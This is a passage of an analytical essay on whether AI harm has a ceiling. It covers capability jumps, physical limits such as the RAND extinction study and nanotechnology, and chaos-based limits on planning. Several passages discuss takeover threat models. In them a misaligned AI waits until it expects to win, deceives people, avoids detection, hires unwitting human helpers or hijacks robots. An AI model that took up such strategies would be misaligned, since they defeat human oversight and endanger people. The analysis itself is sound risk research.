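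Models sometimes gain skills abruptly, which researchers call emergence. Those who think capability grows smoothly reply that many of these jumps result from how tests are scored. If a test gives credit only for a perfectly correct answer, a model that gets steadily closer scores zero until its answer is perfect, then gets full marks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that a model very seldom goes from chance level to above 90% in a single step. The paper found only a few cases, including GPT-3 on mathematical word problems, and two of them involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power.

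Scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, and performance still improved sharply only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to do addition that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Even on a continuous measure, their results formed separate clusters. An average over many models could therefore rise smoothly while individual models jump, a pattern also described in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute. Harm also often resembles the all-or-nothing test, since a bomb that is 95% finished doesn't explode.

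The last premise is that harm stays manageable if capability grows smoothly, because developers can test their safeguards on each model before building a slightly better one. According to the Google DeepMind paper, this approach can handle surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. The paper adds that the main dangers depend on complex plans, which need reliable performance, so even a moderately large jump in ability might not be enough to cause them.

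This is the weakest part of the case. The need for reliability delays the danger, but multiplying the success rates of the steps in a chain suggests that it also makes the eventual rise steeper. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the related point that continuous improvements in AI can suddenly shift the probabilities of the associated risks. A smooth rise in H also wouldn't necessarily produce a series of small disasters to learn from, because a misaligned system might wait to act until it expected to win.

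### The case for jumps

The case for jumps depends partly on the claim that serious harm takes many steps and that one failure ruins the attempt. Sinha and colleagues make this point about long tasks in general, not about harm, and they tested their assumption that a model is equally reliable at every step. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named a word at every turn, and asked for a running total of the numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth it had made a mistake more than half the time. Its mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

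Real chains can also be easier than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave agents long series of connected requests to software services. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of the separate segments, so if failures were independent, it would complete 20 in a row about 35% of the time. It did so 72.7% of the time. Part of the difference comes from lenient grading, since the benchmark ignores some earlier errors, and part seems to be real skill. If failures cluster in a few hard places, success rises more gradually than r^n. But an attacker who trips an alarm may not get to correct the mistake, so the formula is probably more accurate for well-defended targets.

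Another premise is that contests are decisive enough for a modest lead to win nearly everything. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper gives good reason to doubt this. He thinks the formula based on the ratio of the two sides' strengths suits near-ideal conditions, such as an open battlefield with full information. Where there are refuges, poor information and tired victors, he prefers a formula based on the difference in strength, under which even a side that commits nothing keeps some chance of winning or some share of the prize.

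The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is hard to explain on either view. Some commenters on *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* believe the United States could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb but chose not to. Others reply that it had too few bombs, and that its slow bombers might not have got past Soviet fighters. Its overwhelming lead in one weapon did not give it an overwhelming lead in a war. One commenter doubts that the comparison applies to AI, because bombs took years to mass-produce and software can be copied almost instantly.

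The boldest premise is that AI research can become self-propagating. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1959 that no machine mind would be very useful until it was close to a critical size, after which there would soon be many excellent ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later argued that feedback loops and key insights could have much the same effect as a sudden jump. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a simple model of the feedback. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, then

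dA/dt = k A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if λ/β is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

Researchers have estimated this ratio in a few fields. The estimate for computer chess, where the data are best, is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In several other areas of software, the middle estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount, so the evidence is compatible with either outcome. Leaving out the computing power that experiments need makes the model overestimate speed, while assuming that nobody builds more computers makes it underestimate speed. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic shows that the feedback exists, but not that the ratio is above 1.

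Finally, a large jump in H is possible only if there is a large gap in severity between one pathway and the next to come within reach. Such a gap could appear if a self-spreading harm turned out to be easier to cause than some smaller harms. The best objection is that floods, famines, wars and epidemics have killed people in every number from one to tens of millions, so an AI system might find a way to cause harm at each level. But those ways need not come within reach in order of severity.

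## Physical limits: materials, machines and human hands

A model outputs text or other data, which cannot derail a train or spread a disease on its own. A harmful plan also needs actuators, which are anything that turns a decision into a physical effect, such as a robot, a factory or a person who follows instructions. Many people who expect a low limit on AI harm start from this premise.

### The argument for a physical cap

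The first premise is that large harms require moving a lot of matter or releasing a lot of energy. The second is that AI systems have few machines of their own that can act on the physical world. A typical agent has a browser and a rented server, while most factories, laboratories and vehicles still depend on people to load, steer or repair them. The third is that acquiring such machines is slow, expensive and visible. A chemical plant, for example, takes years to build, and suppliers and inspectors would notice it.

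If all three premises hold, H rises with capability only until the system makes the best possible use of the actuators it can reach, and then H levels off. An exchange published by Understanding AI gives the example of a rocket. A million AIs, each thinking at 100 times human speed, could design one much faster than a human team. But somebody would still have to build and test it, and AI has limited room to speed up those steps. Higher test scores don't refute this argument, because it doesn't assume that AI will stay weak.

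### The RAND study

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, made the most direct attempt to check whether AI could overcome such limits. Its researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, also described the work in a Scientific American essay, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

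The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. It then tried to refute this by working through three threats in detail. It asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether AI would try, which is also how H works. But it counted only outcomes in which every human being dies.

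The first scenario was nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three routes the team examined: a government gives AI a part in launch decisions, AI deceives the people who make those decisions, or AI takes control of the systems without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of them to cause extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

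The team could not rule out extinction by engineered pathogens. It thought near-total lethality was probably achievable, and that AI could help a disease spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle would come later, when the AI had to reach surviving communities that had isolated themselves. By then, the infrastructure that keeps AI running would almost certainly have shut down for lack of people to maintain it.

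The third scenario, malicious geoengineering, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tons of these gases, less than the world's annual output of plastic, would leave people nowhere to live. The team called this a true extinction threat but was unsure how AI would be instrumental in it.

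In all three scenarios, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection

H leaves out the AI's inclinations, so it does not include the objective. The other three depend on the AI's capability and access. Vermeer thinks it is plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

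### How much of a ceiling the study provides

Vermeer's arithmetic shows how hard it would be for a pathogen to cause human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995% of humanity, including people on remote islands who might never meet an infected person.

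By the same arithmetic, the study gives little support for a low ceiling on harm. A pathogen that left 800,000 people alive would have killed more than 7.999 billion. The nuclear scenario, which the team judged survivable, could also be far worse than anything in recorded history. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, although researchers dispute how severe a nuclear winter would be. The RAND team's doubts are about the last small fraction of the death toll, which would barely change H if H is measured in deaths.

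Survivors might not be safe for long either. The team notes that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that the severity of an AI catastrophe depends partly on whether the capacity to recover is preserved.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that the RAND team had no reason to assume an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people already know. Its more important objection is that taking control of a population requires far fewer deaths than killing it. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The reply argues that once an AI was in control, it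 could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

One reader replied that this changes the question, since the RAND team had deliberately chosen to study techniques that could kill everyone. That is a fair defence of the study, but not of using it to set a maximum for AI harm. The Rotterdam example also has a weakness. The Dutch surrendered because a large German army was already in the country and more bombing was likely. The example suggests that an AI relying on threats would have to kill far fewer people, but it would still need some comparable force, and therefore actuators.

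### People as actuators

The most obvious way for an AI to act in the physical world is through people, and there are 8 billion of them. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire whoever it needed. Skilled human thieves can steal large sums, though spending them without getting caught is harder. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea.

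People can help do something without understanding what it is. In 2017, at an airport in Malaysia, two women smeared poison on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they had believed it was a prank for a television show. Most of the roughly 130,000 people employed on the Manhattan Project at its peak did not know they were helping to build the first atomic bombs.

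Secrecy gets harder as the number of helpers grows. If each of n people independently has a probability q of reporting the plan, it stays secret with probability

(1 − q)^n

If each helper has a 1% chance (q) of exposing the plan, a plan with 10 helpers stays secret about 90% of the time, one with 100 helpers 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 almost never. Dividing the work into innocent-looking pieces lowers q. The Manhattan Project did this thoroughly, but Soviet spies still learned a great deal about the bomb before its first test. The third premise of the physical cap is therefore fairly strong for large covert projects. It is weak for small ones, because an AI that has parts machined in two different workshops may look like any other customer.

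The premise is also weak when the helpers are willing. People who misuse an AI system have already decided to do harm, and they supply their own labor, money and buildings. If the user is a government, it also has an army and a network of factories, and nobody needs to hide anything from the state. Physical means then limit H only to the harm that government could do with better plans.

### Arsenals, power grids and robots

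Large physical harms involve a lot of matter and energy, but an attacker doesn't have to gather them if someone else already has. Dams, chemical tanks and nuclear arsenals all hold far more destructive energy than it takes to release it, and computers control many of the valves and switches.

In December 2015, hackers remotely switched off parts of Ukraine's electricity network and left about 225,000 customers without power. Several years earlier, a computer worm called Stuxnet had destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by interfering with the equipment that controlled them. In both cases, people used software to cause physical effects through someone else's machines. Repairs and replacements limited the damage. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand, and Iran replaced the centrifuges. An attack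 of this kind does lasting damage only if it breaks equipment faster than people can repair it, or sets off something that spreads.

The number of connected machines is growing. A RAND exercise on advanced AI includes a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that a single software update might be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. It says existing good practice for computer-controlled machines could reduce the danger if companies actually followed it. The second premise will weaken as people buy more robots, because it makes little difference to that premise whether an AI owns a robot or has broken into one. It is much harder to tell whether such machines could eventually keep an AI running without people.

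### Harm through software alone

Some harms need no new physical action, because people depend on computers that can stop working. NotPetya is probably the most expensive cyberattack on record. It began in Ukraine in June 2017 and spread around the world within hours. Western governments blamed the Russian military. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even by paying. According to a White House estimate reported by *Wired*, it did more than 10 billion dollars of damage. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. It recovered in about ten days, partly because one machine in Ghana, disconnected by a power cut, still held the only surviving copy of some essential data.

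The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which cost billions of dollars, was an accident. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time. An attacker with the same access would not have withdrawn the update. The outage is therefore better evidence of how far a single update can reach than of the most harm one could do.

Nobody knows how large a purely digital disaster could be. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London modelled a hypothetical attack on a major payments system and put the loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, 350 times the estimated loss from NotPetya, a real cyberattack in 2017.

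These cases refute the first premise for financial harm. A few megabytes of code did as much financial damage as a severe hurricane, though the attackers moved almost nothing. The premise holds up much better for deaths. Disrupted hospitals have probably cost some patients their lives, but neither NotPetya nor the CrowdStrike outage killed nearly as many people as one would expect from the financial damage. For software alone to kill millions, the disruption would probably have to last long enough to cut off food, water or medicine across a large area. It would also have to withstand the kind of manual repairs that restored Maersk and the Ukrainian grid.

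### The nanotechnology dispute

Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence would not have to depend on existing factories, because it could invent much better ones. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that much of AI's power will come from advancing science and technology. But it says the inventions are hard to predict, just as a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess those of the following century.

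Yudkowsky's best-known example is a machine the size of a bacterium, made of diamond-like material, that copies itself using sunlight and common elements from the air. In his scenario, these machines spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everyone at a set time. If such machines were possible, all three premises would fail, because the first machine would need very little material, its copies would supply the rest, and nobody would see them.

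titotal (2023), in *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, examined how far real research towards such machines had got. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist. The underlying idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed building objects molecule by molecule with tiny mechanical tools. In the early 2000s a small group of scientists set out to do this with diamond. They planned first to place a few atoms, then to assemble complex structures, then to run many tools in parallel, and finally to build a "nanofactory" that could make another nanofactory. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023.

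They did not complete the first. Almost all their work was theoretical, including a simulation of a tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool at that scale has to form a chemical bond with the atoms to hold them, then break away to release them, because it cannot simply grip them. One version of the tool failed in four out of five simulated attempts, and another failed every time. A later simulation found that the better version always worked, but titotal doubts that result. The tools would also ruin each other if they touched.

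Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, ran the only experiments. His group worked on diamond for ten months but obtained only a few images of the surface, which were too poor to show whether an atom had landed in the right place. The group then switched to silicon and had more success with simpler movements of atoms. titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts' forecasts had been much too optimistic, such as Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction that the technology would arrive by 2010.

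Another objection, made in *Grey goo is unlikely*, is that making atoms react in exactly the desired way takes a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms, much like an enzyme. A commenter on titotal's essay argues that diamond-like machines could work precisely because they would be stiff, and that machines made of anything softer would probably resemble living cells, with random errors and a constant need for repair. That would rule out much of what makes the scenario frightening, but not all of it, because living cells already copy themselves and some kill people.

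Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that titotal had answered the wrong question. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce nanofactories soon, and asked instead whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. The two then compared their estimates:

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying diamond-like factory possible in principle? | about 80% | 0–10% |
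| Is a self-copying machine more impressive than existing microbes possible in any material? | about 95% | above 95% |
| Could a million superintelligences build something like it within a few years? | about 50% | probably not |

Kokotajlo admitted that he had more or less made up the 50%, and suspected that titotal's numbers were no better. Yudkowsky broadly endorsed Kokotajlo's reply, and added that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of a known way to build with diamond. Covalently bonded bacteria would avoid the particular difficulty Moriarty met, but building them would still require a great many experiments.

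Their main disagreement is about those experiments. titotal argues that an AI that employs people in a laboratory has to work at human speed, and that to do without them, it must first build an automated laboratory, which also takes people and probably more than a few years. Kokotajlo thinks people would only do the physical work, while superintelligences did all the thinking. He thinks superintelligences with a whole obedient nation working for them might build the laboratory in less than a year, and would need a few years at most. He did not assume that they would work in secret, which he thought would probably be significantly harder. titotal doubts that the AIs would cooperate with one another or that everyone in the nation would keep quiet. Kokotajlo put off answering the point about leaks.

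titotal's evidence is strong against the claim that anyone knows how to build these machines, and much weaker against the claim that a superintelligence could find a way. Some of it has also dated. In 2023 AI helped titotal mostly with writing code and applications, and it now does much more of the work of research. But faster thinking does not remove the need to prepare samples and look at them. In comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the version of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong, titotal stressed that it tested one proposed method and was never meant to refute AI risk as a whole.

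Even a much less exotic version of the technology could raise H. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes it as highly uncertain whether anyone could make self-copying machines that consume the Earth's resources. But it rates it likely that atomically precise manufacturing would make new weapons easier to develop, and cheap to produce in quantity with a very small industrial base. That would undermine the third premise even if the machines could not copy themselves.

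### A permanent cap or a delay

A "cap" can mean that some harm stays out of reach at every level of capability, or only that it takes a long time to reach. titotal and Kokotajlo agree that a galactic civilisation of superintelligences could almost certainly build such machines in a million years if they are possible at all, so their disagreement about this pathway is over how long it would take.

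A simple model shows what the delay depends on. Let R be the years of thinking that a project requires, s the factor by which AI speeds up that thinking, and E the years of building, shipping and experiments that cannot overlap with it. The project then takes

T = E + R/s

Suppose that a 60-year project consists of 45 years of thinking and 15 years of physical work. If AI thinks a thousand times faster, the 45 years shrink to about 16 days, but the physical work still takes 15 years. Thinking even faster would save at most another 16 days, so only reducing the time spent on physical work can shorten the project much more. Intelligence may help with that too, by choosing more informative experiments or finding a way to run many at once. If a superintelligence cut the time for physical work to a tenth, it would finish the project in about a year and a half.

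Over a short period, such as a week, physical limits probably do put a ceiling on harm that requires new factories or new science. They limit harm that uses existing weapons, networks or helpers much less, because E for those pathways may be close to zero. Over decades, the ceiling depends mainly on whether people notice the preparations and stop them.

People can also reduce the maximum harm an AI could cause. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because he thinks people would give up too many benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, all of which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. No AI, however capable, can launch a dismantled warhead. It would have to get a new one built, which would take uranium or plutonium, a factory and a good deal of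 time. A password on a missile system gives less protection as AI improves, because a more capable AI is more likely to find a way round it.

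## Limits on prediction and planning

An AI system that had every machine it needed could still fail because it could not foresee the results of its actions. More intelligence can help design a better factory, but some things seem unpredictable however intelligent the forecaster is. Chaos theory explains why, and several writers have used it to argue that there are limits to what even a superintelligence could do.

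### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If two copies of the system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, then after a time t the distance between them is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets how fast they separate. A forecaster never knows the starting point exactly, so the error in the forecast grows in the same way. If the largest tolerable error is Δ, the forecast stays useful for about

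T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so measuring ten times more accurately adds a fixed amount of time to the horizon rather than making it ten times longer.

AI Impacts illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. There is no friction, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different places, so they leave at slightly different angles and drift apart as they cross the gap. By the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least

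2L/R = 5

An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk could miss it.

Better measurement helps little. If the player can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error reaches 2.4 cm after about three bounces. Placing it a hundred times more precisely raises this to about six bounces, a second hundredfold improvement raises it to about nine, and a third to about twelve. AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the best precision that physics allows. This is probably too strict, since the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors register movements of heavy mirrors far smaller than an atom. But even if someone could place the ball to within a ten-millionth of an atom's width, they would gain only ten more bounces.

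### From chaos to a ceiling on power

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to explain why no real intellect could do this. Combined with similar work by others, their reasoning supports a ceiling on AI's power if four premises hold:

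- Much of the world is chaotic, or about as hard to predict as if it were.
- Intelligence cannot remove the errors in the starting measurements, so it extends the forecast horizon only slowly.
- Nobody can plan reliably beyond that horizon.
- People are already close to the limit of prediction in the matters that decide long struggles for power.

The evidence for chaos is very good for the weather. Heninger and Johnson note that after about 10 days, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local climate. The evidence is weaker for markets and human behaviour. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and an error typically grows by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. If an AI tried to manipulate someone by simulating their brain and testing thousands of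 sentences on it, the simulation would soon stop matching the person. AI Impacts therefore dismisses stories in which an AI's single remark slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice and so starts a chain of events that ends with deadly nanofactories.

But manipulation seldom needs that much detail. A fraudster cannot predict how any one person will respond to an email, but if one recipient in a thousand usually pays, a million emails should bring in about a thousand payments. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, and that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when the details are not. The exceptions are systems whose statistics also change unpredictably, and human societies may well be among them.

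Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises a related argument by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Lawrence argues that looking further ahead takes exponentially more resources because the number of possible futures grows so fast, and that past some point extra intelligence brings little benefit. Sotala agrees that the limits are real but replies that people may be far from them.

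### Barak and Edelman on long-term strategy

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that people are close enough to the limit on prediction and planning for an AI's advantage to be small. They expect AI to surpass people at engineering, hacking and other work that someone can check as soon as it is finished, but nobody can tell whether a strategy spanning many years is good until it has played out. They claim that as the planning horizon lengthens, the best available method becomes a simple rule of thumb, which takes only moderate skill to use.

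Barak and Edelman also think a superintelligence would face people who have their own AI systems for all the short-term work, such as finding software flaws or designing defences, rather than the unaided people in most stories of an AI takeover. They imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, if any, because both firms get the same help with everything except long-term strategy.

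Barak and Edelman's evidence comes partly from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above, and mayors about 0.6. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores.

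This is weak support for a claim about superintelligence. The scores show who gets these jobs, not who does them well, and they cover only the human range of ability. AI Impacts suggests that companies might accept a lower score in exchange for other qualities a leader needs, such as charisma. It finds the argument interesting but thinks people with narrow AI tools would probably still lose to a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. One reader of the essay objected more simply that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does.

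They had another reason for optimism, which is less convincing now. If a system in training gets a reward only at the end of a long task, and any step may lead to a dead end, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model and reinforcement learning had had little success outside games. Developers have since used it to train agents that complete software tasks lasting many hours, though those tasks have clear tests of success that a ten-year political strategy lacks.

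### How close people are to the limit

A common objection to this argument is that, if it were right, people could not plan either. Chaos affects human planners too, yet the United States decided in 1961 to land someone on the Moon and did so eight years later. Engineers relied on things they could predict, such as orbits, and tested the rest as they went, so they did not need to forecast the state of the world in 1969.

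The objection refutes only the claim that long plans are impossible. Someone who believes in the ceiling can still reply that people have already found most of the predictable parts of the world, so AI has little left to exploit. AI Impacts compares three games. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no AI can do better. In pinball, nobody can predict more than a few bounces ahead. In chess, people turned out to be far below the best possible play. Researchers can partly measure how much room there is above human ability in forecasting.

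Weather is the best-studied case. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the errors in today's starting measurements tenfold would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days, to about two weeks. Further cuts would help less, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in the position of a large storm. The formula with a single λ therefore overstates the gain from better measurements.

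AI has moved weather forecasts closer to that limit. In results published in 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of the measures tested, in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. In 2025 the company reported that a newer model predicted a tropical cyclone's position five days ahead about as accurately as the European system did three and a half days ahead.

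The two-week limit is now less certain. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, and obtained useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. They chose those conditions using the weather that followed, so nobody could have made the forecasts at the time. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another AI weather model did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, a flaw that could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Even forecasts 30 days ahead could not predict next year's storms.

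Politics and economics may leave more room for improvement. Sotala describes a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants, called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, and they probably did not consider vastly more factors. So skill alone roughly tripled how far ahead they could forecast at that level of accuracy. But accuracy on geopolitical questions still falls towards chance at three to five years.

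AI systems have recently caught up with these experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave GPT-4.5 a Brier score of 0.101 on its ForecastBench test, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

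Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new round with human forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price for many questions, and that none of the 527 on the leaderboard, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. Because copying the price does so well, the leaderboard is a poor test of whether AI has surpassed people.

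A live contest avoids relying on old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a statistical tie. The top four individual places still went to people. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the separate Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

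AI has therefore closed a large gap in about a year, and the results so far don't show whether it will pull far ahead of the best human forecasters or level off near them. The questions also don't quite test the skill a planner needs. Most are about whether something will happen, but a planner has to know what will happen if they take a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

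### Steering instead of predicting

Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and brings it back, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic, rather than trying to predict a dozen bounces. AI Impacts concedes that experts play this way. This weakens the claim that nobody can plan reliably beyond the forecast horizon, because a player can keep scoring for hours without knowing where the ball will be in ten seconds.

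Someone who can correct errors as they arise needs even less foresight. In the simplified game, suppose a device could nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its course after every bounce. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next disk, and the device would then correct it. The device could keep the ball on course indefinitely by forecasting only one bounce ahead. Similarly, experimental fusion reactors adjust their magnets thousands of times a second to hold a plasma that would otherwise escape almost at once.

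The same reasoning applies to slower decisions. The economics paper *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) models someone who keeps adjusting to a changing environment, and finds that short-run predictions can partly replace long-run ones. An AI running a fraud could watch which messages worked and change the rest, without planning the whole scheme in advance.

A system can correct its plan only if it sees the result of each action soon enough to respond and keeps its access while it does so. Correction is harder when the plan is secret, because every adjustment is another chance for somebody to notice. Some steps cannot be corrected. Once a pathogen is spreading, for instance, its maker cannot recall it or repair its genes.

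Speed, precision and force can also make up for poor foresight. Researchers at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. A fast camera detects the shape a person's hand is starting to form, and the robot forms the winning shape too quickly for the person to notice the delay, so it doesn't need to predict the person's choice. Force is a less efficient substitute. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of blast damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so a missile that misses by twice as much needs a warhead about eight times as powerful to do the same damage. AI systems already have speed, at least in software, but how much force they can use depends mostly on what they have access to.

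Finally, a plan need not be reliable to count towards H. If p is 10%, a plan can fail nine times out of ten and still count. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who give poker and warfare as examples of very uncertain activities that still reward skill. A good poker player wins most of the money without being able to predict the next card.

### The foresight needed to destroy and to govern

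Governing a system means keeping it within a fairly narrow range of conditions for a long time. An electricity grid has to match supply and demand every second, and a government has to keep food and money flowing and maintain order year after year. To destroy the system, an attacker only has to push it out of that range once, in any direction. An attacker can cause a blackout without knowing which cities will lose power first.

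A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a ruler has a 99% chance of keeping control in any given month, and the months are independent. The chance of keeping control for ten years is then

0.99^120 ≈ 30%

An attacker who has a 1% chance of success each month and can keep trying has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once over ten years. Real attackers may get caught after the first attempt, so their chances are usually worse. But small errors of foresight add to the ruler's risk over time, while an attacker can make many and still succeed.

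In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, then spent years failing to establish a stable order, even though they had overwhelming force throughout. Rebuilding the country required them to predict how millions of people would react to one another over several years, which was harder than predicting how an army would fight over a few weeks.

Unpredictability can make destruction much worse than anyone intended, but it does not make such destruction easy to cause on purpose. Gavrilo Princip killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in June 1914, after an accomplice's bomb had missed that morning and the archduke's driver had taken a wrong turn. The killing set off a crisis that led to the First World War, in which millions died. Princip did not foresee this. The example adds little to H, however, because most assassinations do not start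 wars, and someone who wanted a world war could not have relied on an assassination to start one.

Some kinds of destruction require a lot of foresight. A state that wants to ruin its enemy without ruining itself has to predict where the damage will stop, and so does a misaligned AI that still depends on power stations and chip factories. Killing every human would also be much more like governing than a single attack, because reaching the isolated survivors in RAND's pathogen scenario would take sustained effort in a world the attack had already made much harder to predict.

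Limits on prediction are therefore a better reason to doubt that an AI could rule the world for decades than to doubt that it could cause one enormous disaster. Barak and Edelman set aside the use of AI to build more lethal weapons, a risk they say is real.

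## How much real-world effect extra intelligence buys

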